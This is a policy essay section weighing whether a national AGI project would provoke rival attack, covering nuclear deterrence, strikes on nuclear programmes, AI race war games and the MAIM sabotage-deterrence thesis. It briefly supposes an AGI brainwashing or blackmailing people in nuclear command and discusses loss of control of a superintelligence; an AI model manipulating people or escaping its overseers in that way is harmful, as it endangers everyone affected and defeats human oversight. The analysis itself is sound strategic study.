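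A state with AGI could try to escape retaliation by destroying all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in one attack. It would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse in full. Suppose a country has 200 launchers and each has a 99% chance of being destroyed, independently of the others. Two would survive on average, and the chance that none survived would be only 13%. The defender could make the attack harder still with cheap decoys.

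A cyberattack might avoid this problem, because an AI that broke into the enemy's command system could disable every launcher at once. Fearon replies that states can isolate these systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now. The damage would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Some radio links can't be cut off, and Fearon admits he is guessing when he says he would be surprised if there were no clever way to secure them. He isn't sure what anyone could do if AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people in the command system, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five worst problems.

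The other way to escape retaliation would be a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks this would be even harder to achieve, because the defender would face decoys and hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. Nuclear weapons also don't have to arrive by missile. A country that feared an American shield could smuggle small bombs into the US, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia's worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo.

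Fearon uses "AGI" for everything from today's language models to superintelligence, and his argument is much stronger for systems closer to today's. He complains that people can't discuss policy sensibly if they may credit a superintelligence with any power that physics allows. This is fair, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would lack those powers. His best evidence is that the defender has many cheap countermeasures, including some that need no AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that AGI might also help the defender by making nuclear weapons harder to destroy in some respects.

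If Fearon is right, p is small, and China has little to gain by attacking an American project. If he is wrong, American superintelligence might one day make China's weapons useless, but China would have to strike before then, and the US would still have its nuclear weapons. In either case, those American weapons would help deter an open attack on the data centres, though not necessarily covert sabotage.

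But Chinese leaders would act on their own view of AGI, which might differ from Fearon's. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, warns in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralizing its deterrent. The state could feel this even if the rival's AI had no such ability.

A state with that fear could also repair its deterrent. Fearon expects governments to do this because they have done so before. China could build more mobile launchers and decoys or, as a colleague suggested to him, put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could hunt them. He concedes that such measures would be costly and might bring new dangers, but they would give a frightened government an alternative to attacking.

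## Evidence from past strikes on weapons programmes and from war games

No state has bombed another's AGI project, so there is no record of how governments behave when they fear one. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear weapons programmes, which also threatened to give a rival a power it had lacked. Researchers have also run games in which players act as governments and AI companies.

### How often states attack nuclear programmes

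Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when attackers targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a state without nuclear weapons. Many took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. The Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s. Neither case shows that a weapons programme can cause a war.

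*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines why states attack some nuclear programmes and not others. It covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. A state was more likely to do either if the two states had fought before, if the state with the programme was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests diverged. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the study's code on its data and got the same estimate for the effect of earlier fighting. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but it doesn't test whether the study chose and classified its cases well.

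By these measures, a Chinese AGI project would be more likely to be attacked than an American one. The US and China fought each other in Korea and their interests diverge, but only China is highly autocratic. However, the finding about autocracy may partly reflect who the attackers were, since the US and Israel were responsible for several of the best-known cases.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. States accepted serious consequences if they thought a particular country's nuclear weapons would seriously threaten their security. This seems to support the attack objection, but every target in the data lacked nuclear weapons. The attackers risked air raids, missiles or a conventional war, while a country that attacked an American AGI project would risk nuclear retaliation against its cities.

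### Four cases

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study in 1964 argued that an attack would probably only delay China, and that a small Chinese arsenal wouldn't change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. That September, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

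China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, although it was still formally allied with the Soviet Union, which had many. So the US held back mainly because its officials thought they could live with a nuclear China. Delaney and Mueller think Beijing might similarly decide it could live with coming second in AI. But US officials in 1964 knew roughly what a few bombs could do, whereas Chinese leaders would have to guess at the capabilities of an American superintelligence.

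On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, was already fighting Iran, and did not go to war with Israel over the raid. Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, which defenders of the attack count as a success. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much more determined weapons programme, this time based on enriching uranium. The Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended that programme. Israel had a better result in 2007, when it bombed a reactor in Syria, which neither retaliated nor rebuilt the reactor.

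Stuxnet was a computer worm that most experts attribute to the US and Israel. It made uranium centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran, spin at damaging speeds while showing their operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, replaced them and went on enriching uranium. Estimates of how long the worm delayed Iran's nuclear programme range from almost no time to about two years. No war followed, though US officials blamed Iran for later cyberattacks on American banks.

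In the fourth and most violent case, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, military leaders and scientists on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined nine days later. Iran, which still had no nuclear weapons, fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at a US base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June. The Pentagon said the strikes had set the programme back by up to two years, but an early assessment by its own intelligence agency had estimated only months. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of its highly enriched uranium.

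In 2026 the US and Israel attacked Iran again. This time Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which nearly a fifth of the world's oil passes, according to NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare*. The strikes of 2025 clearly hadn't settled the matter, though it would be too simple to blame the second war on them, since the two countries had many quarrels with Iran.

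These cases give a government little reason to expect one attack to end an AGI project. Iraq and Iran both carried on after being attacked, and their programmes became harder to inspect. The US has far more money and expertise than either country, so it could probably rebuild faster.

### Targets that could strike back

The attackers in these cases chose countries that couldn't destroy them. Nuclear powers have been much more cautious with one another. The US had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until 1949, and some American officers and officials argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up an arsenal. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower rejected preventive war. In 1969, after border clashes, Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not attack, even though China had only a small arsenal at the time.

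These cases don't prove that nuclear weapons deterred attack. Truman refused to attack the Soviet Union even before it had the bomb, and once a rival has nuclear weapons, an attack can no longer stop it from getting them. A US AGI project would be an unusual target because the US already has a large nuclear arsenal and might be about to gain something more powerful.

The nearest precedent may be the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders feared that it would let the US attack without suffering retaliation. They protested, studied countermeasures and tried to limit the plan through arms talks, but they didn't bomb American laboratories. This is encouraging, although the shield was never close to working, so Moscow never had to decide whether to attack before it was finished.

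Nuclear weapons don't deter every attack on their owner. In June 2025 Ukraine destroyed Russian bombers that could carry nuclear weapons, using drones its agents had smuggled into Russia in lorries. Russia had launched its full-scale invasion more than three years earlier, so the attack is much better evidence of what a country will do when it is already fighting for survival than of what China would do in peacetime.

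### The data centres in the Gulf

In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed near a third in Bahrain damaged it. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) quotes Amazon's account of structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report, says that Iran deliberately targeted American data centres the day after the US and Israel began their attack.

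Amazon could move much of the work elsewhere. It divides each of its regions into at least three zones, with separate buildings up to 100 kilometres apart, so that one can take over when another fails. AP found that disruption was local and limited. NDTV reported more serious effects, with stranded air passengers and a two-day closure of the UAE stock market because of the outages. But a country under drone attack has other reasons to close its airports and stock exchange.

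The damage lasted much longer than the disruption. Six months later, Amazon still hadn't restored the site in Bahrain or one of its zones in the UAE, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that the company had given no date for finishing the repairs and that the UAE was considering underground data centres.

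A few drones can put a data centre out of use for more than half a year. These buildings are huge and hard to hide, an IT professor told AP. According to the same article, their guards, fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. Amazon's customers could move to computers in other regions, but a national AGI project that needed most of the country's best chips in one place would have few chips elsewhere to fall back on.

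The attack is much weaker evidence about whether a rival would start a war over AI. Iran was already under attack and wasn't trying to stop anyone from building AGI. Its targets were commercial data centres that served banks, businesses and governments. The sites were also within a few hundred kilometres of Iran, whereas China would have to reach the US with long-range missiles or smuggle in drones, as Ukraine did in Russia. Destroying a data centre might not destroy the AI either, if its owner kept copies of the model weights elsewhere.

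Even so, such attacks may affect where companies build. In May 2025 the UAE announced plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre complex, with OpenAI as its first tenant. By September 2026 OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease, according to Hindustan Times, though it isn't clear that the drones were the reason. If companies built such projects in the US instead, the computers would be harder for Iran to hit, but a rival would have more reason to consider an attack on American soil.

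### Intelligence Rising

Unlike the historical cases, a game can include a nuclear-armed state that is about to build AGI while its rival watches. In *Intelligence Rising*, players represent the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators learned from running 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

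Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two actions of any kind, such as signing a treaty or blockading Taiwan, and decides which AI research to pursue. Teams commit to their decisions before they know what the others have chosen, and can keep them secret. The facilitator then works out the results from each team's scores for soft, military and cyber power, often with a roll of the dice. The most advanced AI in the game is either an agent with its own goals or a broad collection of AI services. When a team deploys it, another roll helps decide whether it is safe.

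Most games had 8 to 12 players. The players included university students and staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

In "quite a few games", the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The attacker was usually a government allied with a domestic company. For example, China and Tencent might launch a cyber operation to halt or steal Alphabet's research. Some attackers used troops or autonomous weapons, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. Fighting never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the survivors a reason to deploy their AI in a hurry. After the games, the facilitators were much more worried that a race could lead to war.

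The games don't show that government control provoked the attacks. China sometimes responded violently when both governments had mostly left AI to companies, particularly if two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. Players tended to portray companies as more reckless than either government. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that nationalization, especially with an international agreement, gave players their best chance of a good result. Direct competition between states, which often required nationalization, occurred in a large minority of games. But the study gives no attack rates for games with and without it, so it can't settle whether a national project is more dangerous than private competition.

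Secrecy made the games less stable. Players seemed more alarmed by a build-up of cyber power than by a military build-up, perhaps because they could see the military one but often not the cyber one. Many teams learned only near the end that somebody had stolen their research. Stealing a model could suddenly let one side catch up with another, which sometimes led to negotiations and sometimes to further attacks.

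### How far the rules produced the attacks

Players could propose almost any action, so no team had to attack. But the rules made attacking attractive, because each team had its own conditions for victory and the game was, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it, implicitly zero-sum. The designers also set a faster pace of AI progress than they expected in reality, although they later thought it had been surprisingly accurate.

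Because a war game also has to end, a player who attacks on the last turn never has to govern a ruined country, and one who waits never learns that coming second was bearable. Real leaders would have to live with the aftermath of either choice, so they might be more cautious than the players.

The facilitators' views could also affect the results. They helped design the game, partly to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI. They also wrote the study and judged whether players' actions succeeded. They filled in a record after only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are unusually worried about AI. Most players were from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable playing China than Western governments or companies. Their decisions are therefore weak evidence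 of what Chinese leaders would do.

The games do support the weaker claim that people who believe advanced AI will bring lasting dominance may attack to stop a rival from gaining it. Burdette and Demelash also found that much depends on leaders' beliefs about AI. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome depended on an agreement to let each state keep its own form of government. Researchers could test the effects of such an agreement and of a government project by running the same game many times with and without each, and counting the attacks.

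### The US response to a Chinese project

RAND has tested the opposite situation, in which the US discovers a national AGI project in China. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise called *Two Moonshots*. The players played advisers to the US president in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party was going to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

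The players disagreed about what to do, largely because they disagreed about AI. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up their own country's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought that building AGI first would give a country an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures.

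This supports part of the attack objection, since news of a national project led some players to favour tougher action against its owner. But "countering" a rival can mean export controls as well as sabotage, and players often recommended investing more and relaxing energy regulations, which is closer to racing than to fighting. The exercise is also weaker evidence about how a crisis would escalate, because the players all advised the same government and no opposing team responded to them. It didn't include a version in which Chinese companies made the same progress without a state project, so it can't show how much of the alarm was due to the state's involvement.

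The players also doubted that they could take China's 12-month timetable or the American company's announcement at face value, and they wanted the government to get better at assessing technical claims like these. A real president might have no better information when deciding whether to attack.

Sarah Kreps, who studied strikes on nuclear programmes with Fuhrmann, thinks much of the danger comes from this uncertainty. In her chapter of the collection she wrote with colleagues, she argues that a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives makes miscalculation more likely, and that faster development could therefore make relations between states more stable. If she is right, a national project might reduce one danger by shortening that period, though it would also leave less time for safety research and diplomacy. The end of the period might also be hard to recognize. China's test in October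 1964 left no doubt that it had the bomb, but if an AI company announces that it has built AGI, governments may disagree about whether to believe it.

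## The deterrence argument against a Manhattan Project for AI

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a government would be foolish to start a national AGI project if a rival would wreck it before it finished. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which supplied data and software to AI companies and the US military. They call their thesis Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that is supposed to have kept the US and the Soviet Union from attacking each other with nuclear weapons.

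They argue mainly against what they call the monopoly strategy, in which a single government-led project seeks a decisive strategic advantage. They also oppose leaving AI companies alone, since terrorists could then get hold of dangerous models. They don't support a voluntary moratorium either, because armies want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. So unlike Tegmark, they expect the AI race to continue, and they want to keep it away from superintelligence.

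### The argument in steps

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect superintelligence to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In a Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks imagined a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly gains 100,000 artificial ones, each working at 100 times human speed. He and his co-authors think anyone who ran such a process at full speed with today's safeguards would probably lose control of it.

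For an American project with China as the rival, the argument goes like this:

1. If the project builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, the US could dominate every other country, perhaps with a weapon that makes their nuclear arsenals useless.
2. If the project loses control of its superintelligence, everyone is in danger, including China.
3. China therefore has a reason to stop the project whether or not it expects the Americans to keep control.
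4. China has the means to stop it, from quiet sabotage to missiles, and the US can't reliably protect it.
5. China will therefore disable an open bid for dominance before it finishes.
6. The US can foresee this, so it has no good reason to make the bid.

The same reasoning applies to a Chinese project with the US as the rival.

This argument, unlike Tegmark's, doesn't depend on loss of control. Chinese leaders only have to believe superintelligence is possible, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Hendrycks's post about the paper, *On the rationality of deterring ASI*.

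How much China has to fear does depend on control, though. Let c be the chance that the US keeps control of a superintelligence it has built. As in Katzke and Futerman's example, let w be the badness of foreign domination as a fraction of the badness of losing control. The harm China expects is then

(1 − c) + cw

If Chinese leaders consider domination as bad as extinction, w is 1 and the harm is 1 regardless of c. If they consider it half as bad, the harm is 0.75 when c is 0.5 and 0.55 when c is 0.9. Progress in AI safety would therefore give China less reason to attack, unless its leaders considered the two outcomes equally bad.

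Step 5 also depends on how China would weigh American retaliation, about which the authors say little.

### A compound in the desert

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the US-China Commission's proposal would lead the government to use the Defense Production Act to direct AI chips to a compound in the desert, where top researchers would try to build superintelligence. In their view, satellites would easily find the compound, and an enemy could attack it. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that people would also notice if several hundred leading researchers suddenly went missing.

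*Superintelligence Strategy* added the desert site to the Commission's proposal. The Commission asked for long-term contracts and priority for defence orders, which could have let the researchers stay in San Francisco, and its goal was AGI, not superintelligence. The paper's description better fits Aschenbrenner's plan for a secure site. But either project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can detect anywhere.

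Hendrycks and his co-authors also expect staffing problems, since many of the best researchers at American AI companies are Chinese citizens. A project that excluded them would lose much of its talent. If it kept them, the Chinese government could pressure their families at home. Hendrycks stressed in the podcast that he wasn't accusing these researchers of spying. Birthplace is also a poor guide to loyalty. Theodore Hall, who passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, was born in New York.

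The monopoly strategy also assumes a large American lead, but by March 2025 Hendrycks thought American models were no longer far enough ahead of Chinese ones.

### The diagram of outcomes

The paper includes a tree diagram of what could follow if the US began a superintelligence project. The diagram branches first on whether China attacks, and an attack leads to escalation.

If China doesn't attack, either China or the US pulls ahead and starts an intelligence recursion. If the leading country loses control of it, everyone dies, which the paper calls "omnicide". If it keeps control and the AI produces a superweapon, it crushes the other country. But the recursion may also produce no such weapon. In the paper's example of this, the US wins the race and keeps control, yet the balance of power hardly changes. Beijing still treats the attempt as a grave provocation, so the US has made an enemy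 angrier and gained little. The paper concludes that the typical outcome of a project is extreme escalation and the worst is omnicide.

Only one path through the diagram ends in American victory. China must hold back, the US must pull ahead, the US must keep control of the AI, and the AI must produce a decisive weapon. The diagram gives no probabilities for these events, so the numbers here are invented. They generously assume that each event has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, and that China would be as likely as the US to keep control if it pulled ahead. The chance of American victory is then about 24%, only slightly higher than the 21% chance of omnicide. Most of the remaining probability is escalation.

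However, the diagram leaves out several possibilities. The two governments might strike a bargain halfway through. The US might win and choose not to crush anyone. China might carry out a small attack that the US ignores, just as Syria ignored Israel's bombing of its reactor in 2007. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, also finds the diagram too pessimistic, because states have rarely launched such attacks and an attack doesn't automatically lead to escalation.

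MAIM works only if Mowshowitz is partly right, because it depends on states being able to sabotage each other's projects without starting a war. The diagram, however, treats sabotage as the start of an escalating conflict. *Superintelligence Strategy* answers that sabotage is less dangerous if both sides expect it and have prepared for it.

### From spying to missiles

*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges China's possible responses on an escalation ladder, a Cold War term for a series of increasingly hostile steps. The mildest is espionage, through which China would learn what the project was doing. Covert sabotage by hackers or insiders could then make a model's training fail or give a disappointing result. Cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply would be harder to disguise. Physical strikes on the same targets come next, and the final step is attacks on many data centres at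 once or threats against things unrelated to AI.

They doubt that anyone would need missiles. Hendrycks called physical strikes "pretty needless" in the podcast, because milder methods should be enough. Developers can't fully predict how training a large model will turn out, so they might mistake covert sabotage for bad luck. This would make retaliation less likely, but it would also weaken the deterrent, because a project director who thinks a bug ruined the model will fix the bug and try again.

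"Superintelligence Strategy" compares covert sabotage of a rival's AI project to Stuxnet, but that example is discouraging for its argument because Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by two years at most. The paper does acknowledge that the standoff it describes might only postpone superintelligence, but a long delay would require repeated sabotage.

### Why they think burying the data centres would fail

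Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the US would struggle to protect its project because nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Iran's 2026 attacks in the Gulf have since shown that even drones can put a data centre out of use for months.

Data centres deep underground would be safer from missiles, but the authors estimate that they would take three to five times as long to build, or six to ten years if an ordinary one took two. The total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, some of which would otherwise have bought chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would also be difficult, and expanding it to hold ten times as many chips would be harder still. The authors don't show how they arrived at these estimates. The cost is also less prohibitive than it was, since four American companies plan to spend more than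 that on AI in 2026 alone.

The better deterrence argument is that building the site underground wouldn't stop spies or hackers. Someone on the staff could still tamper with the model, and a rival could sabotage the site during the years of construction. A rival could also threaten something else the US values, such as its power grid, long before the project was ready.

Hendrycks argues in *On the rationality of deterring ASI* that protecting a project's secrets from espionage by a superpower would take so much time and money that the US would become less competitive in AI. Aschenbrenner thinks the US must accept that tradeoff.

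### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Under MAD, a country that suffers a nuclear attack destroys the attacker's cities in return, so it needs weapons that would survive the attack. Under MAIM, a country acts before its rival has the dangerous capability. Scholars of deterrence would call MAD deterrence by punishment and MAIM mostly deterrence by denial, since MAIM threatens to make the rival's project fail.

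The threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is in one respect more believable than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A government that has already lost its cities saves nobody by destroying the enemy's, so an attacker might hope it would hold back. But sabotage removes the danger, at least for a while, so a frightened government has a good reason to carry it out.

But the side making the bid has much less to lose. Suppose dominance would be worth V to the US, the project costs C, and sabotage would stop it with probability s. If the US loses only the cost of the project when sabotage succeeds, the bid is worth making as long as

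(1 − s)V > C

If dominance is worth ten times what the project costs, sabotage must have at least a 90% chance of success to deter the bid. Suppose a nuclear attack would bring the same gain, but retaliation would do the attacker 20 times as much harm as the gain is worth. A chance of retaliation of only about 5% is then enough to deter the attack. Nuclear deterrence can therefore work with much more doubt about whether the other side would respond than MAIM can with doubt about whether sabotage would succeed. This example leaves out the danger that the US would lose control of its own AI, which would make the bid less attractive.

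Violations are also easier to recognize in nuclear deterrence than in AI deterrence. A nuclear attack is a clear red line, as Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, but there is no comparable moment when AI research becomes a bid for dominance.

MAIM would add to nuclear deterrence, not replace it, and Hendrycks admits that he chose the acronym largely to allude to MAD. The history of the bomb doesn't support the comparison very well either. The Soviet Union spied on the original Manhattan Project but didn't sabotage it, and the US then held a nuclear monopoly for four years, which is the kind of monopoly MAIM would have to prevent.

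The idea of attacking data centres is also older than MAIM. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI. He wanted its signatories to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. MAIM requires no treaty, because each state would act to protect itself.

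### Forecast and recommendation

The authors say they are describing a situation, and deny that they want states to attack each other's AI facilities. Delaney separates two claims that readers have often confused. The first is a forecast that threats or acts of sabotage will stop the US from building superintelligence alone, which he gives about a 25% chance. The second is a recommendation that governments make such a standoff more likely and more stable. The recommendation could be right even if the forecast is wrong, since governments might need to do a lot of work to create the standoff.

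The forecast also seems premature. The paper calls MAIM the default today, but Hendrycks said in the podcast that he was describing a later world and that he didn't think China was considering such sabotage yet. The threat can't deter anyone until governments make it, which he expects them to do once they grasp how powerful AI may become.

Other statements by Hendrycks, Schmidt and their allies are more openly about policy. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt urge the US to make clear that it will retaliate against a rival's destabilizing AI project, and to expand its capacity for cyberattacks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* calls the paper "a call to action" that would help ensure American leadership. A Chinese reader might reasonably conclude that the Americans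 wanted to deter China without being deterred themselves. But the case against an American project depends on China being able to make the same threat.

A comment on Hendrycks's post complains that the paper presents what its authors want as inevitable, as Aschenbrenner's essays did. The complaint matters more for MAIM than for most forecasts, because deterrence works only if leaders believe in it. If enough officials in Washington and Beijing read that sabotage is the normal response to a bid for dominance, they may come to treat it that way.

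### Conditions for a stable standoff

Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect MAIM to remain stable on its own. Hendrycks compares it to the Cold War, when the superpowers had to negotiate limits to keep deterrence stable.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that each government should know in advance what the other would do at each stage of escalation. Otherwise, a state might mistake an attack on one AI project for the beginning of a war. The paper also recommends that states get better at cyberattacks on AI projects, so that none feels a need to use missiles.

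They recommend remote sites for data centres, so that an attack wouldn't kill people in a nearby city or cut off their electricity. This fits their aim even though they object to a compound in the desert, because a project at a remote site would struggle to win a race in secret, and a rival could stop it without killing many people. However, a rival may be more willing to attack if few people would die.

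*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes that governments let rivals see enough to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. It cites as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed countries to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. The paper also raises an idea it calls speculative, that a future AI system might inspect a rival's code and report only whether the project was keeping to agreed limits, so that no human inspector would learn its secrets.

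The most demanding condition is that each side must stay vulnerable. The model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the US and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. If one side could shoot down most of the other's missiles, it might think it could attack safely. Under the deterrence proposal, governments would similarly agree not to harden their largest data centres, because even a rumour of such work could alarm a rival. In his post, Hendrycks gives security against terrorists much higher priority than security against superpowers. The treaty shows that governments can accept this kind of vulnerability for decades, though the US left it in 2002 to build missile defences.

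MAIM also works only between governments that care about their own survival. "Superintelligence Strategy" therefore proposes tracking AI chips and keeping them away from terrorists and reckless states, much as governments guard the materials for nuclear weapons.

The standoff is meant to be temporary. If relations between the powers improved, several governments could together supervise a slow intelligence recursion, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement on how to share the benefits. Superintelligence would still arrive, but without any one country seizing it. Critics doubt that the US and China would ever meet these conditions. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the thesis against these critics.

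### Military AI without a race

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang share the fear that a national project would provoke attack, but they have much less sympathy for the objection that it would militarize AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, they consider AI-enhanced weapons, intelligence systems and command structures crucial to a country's strength. They want the US to secure a supply of drones that doesn't depend on Chinese parts, use AI in military command, and build AI systems for hacking.

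They do worry about armies that rely too heavily on AI. A commander who receives recommendations faster than he can think may approve all of them, and a small error could grow into a "flash war" before anyone intervened. But they consider human approval less important for every minor engagement than for severe or escalatory attacks, so they would apparently accept some of the autonomous weapons that Anthropic refused to support in its dispute with the Pentagon.

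"Superintelligence Strategy" comes closest to the militarization objection when it discusses how much risk a state will run. It recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and raises the concern that officials in a race would accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI. It favors a limit close to the three-in-a-million chance attributed to Compton.

They blame rivalry, not military control, for this appetite for risk. Hendrycks doesn't expect companies to be more careful, because he thinks competition largely determines what they do. The paper still counts nationalization as too much government control, and recommends mandatory testing and clearer legal liability for AI companies instead. A government could follow that advice, buy AI for every branch of its armed forces and stay within MAIM's rules, as long as it didn't try to reach superintelligence alone.

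## Whether threats of sabotage would stop a project

Many critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) accept that China could have good reason to sabotage an American bid for superintelligence, but they doubt that the threat of sabotage would stop the United States from trying.

David Abecassis of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed seven conditions for successful deterrence in April 2025, in an essay that gives his own views and not MIRI's. A threat works if:

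1. the other side can't do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line, the point at which the threat takes effect;
2. the side making the threat can see when the other crosses the line;
3. it can tell the other side clearly where the line is;
4. it has the means to carry out the threat;
5. it has the will to do so, despite the cost to itself;
6. the threatened harm outweighs what the other side hopes to gain;
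7. the other side's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

Abecassis thinks the weakest part of MAIM is its red line, which he finds unclear and impossible to monitor. He also suspects that sabotage would only delay a project, and that a delay wouldn't deter a government that hoped to dominate the world.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to Abecassis and other critics in September 2025, arguing that many objections judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, though it doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who launched an attack. That answers some objections, but Abecassis's conditions would apply just as well to a threat of tariffs, so MAIM has to meet them too.

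### Seeing how close a project is

Jason Ross Arnold argues in the AI Frontiers essay on observability that MAIM relies too much on monitoring computing power, chips and data centres, since satellites can't detect better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient ways of learning from data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost far less to develop than the leading American models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them, although the US government had been watching Chinese AI closely for years.

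Better algorithms also make a project easier to hide. A reader commenting on Delaney's review of the debate estimates that training becomes about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $4 million in five years. This matters most if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability. A project trying to build the best possible model will keep buying every chip it can get, and those chips will be visible.

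Arnold worries that if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American analysts might mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, and that they might miss a new model design until it was too late to respond. Even good intelligence would produce mostly false alarms if real bids for superintelligence were rare. If five of 100 large AI projects were real bids, analysts who recognized 90% of the real bids and wrongly flagged 10% of the other projects would raise 14 alarms on average, about two-thirds of them false.

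A declared national project would make this easier, because a rival would have one obvious suspect instead of a dozen companies. But the rival would still have to judge how close the project was to success. Spying could reveal that, but an agent who copies a laboratory's files to measure its progress also steals its methods, so the victim can't tell monitoring from theft. Arnold expects the victim to respond with more secrecy, and possibly with false reports that it is behind.

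Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, predicted in a March 2025 commentary that governments would watch each other's AI with near-paranoid intensity, and that MAIM could become a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr repeated the warning early in 2026 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because nuclear deterrence held when neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first.

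Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. In their view, governments that can't see what their rivals are doing may attack too early, and MAIM at least offers them inspections and ways to verify where chips are. They also think security at most AI companies is so lax that a well-resourced country can find out what it wants to know.

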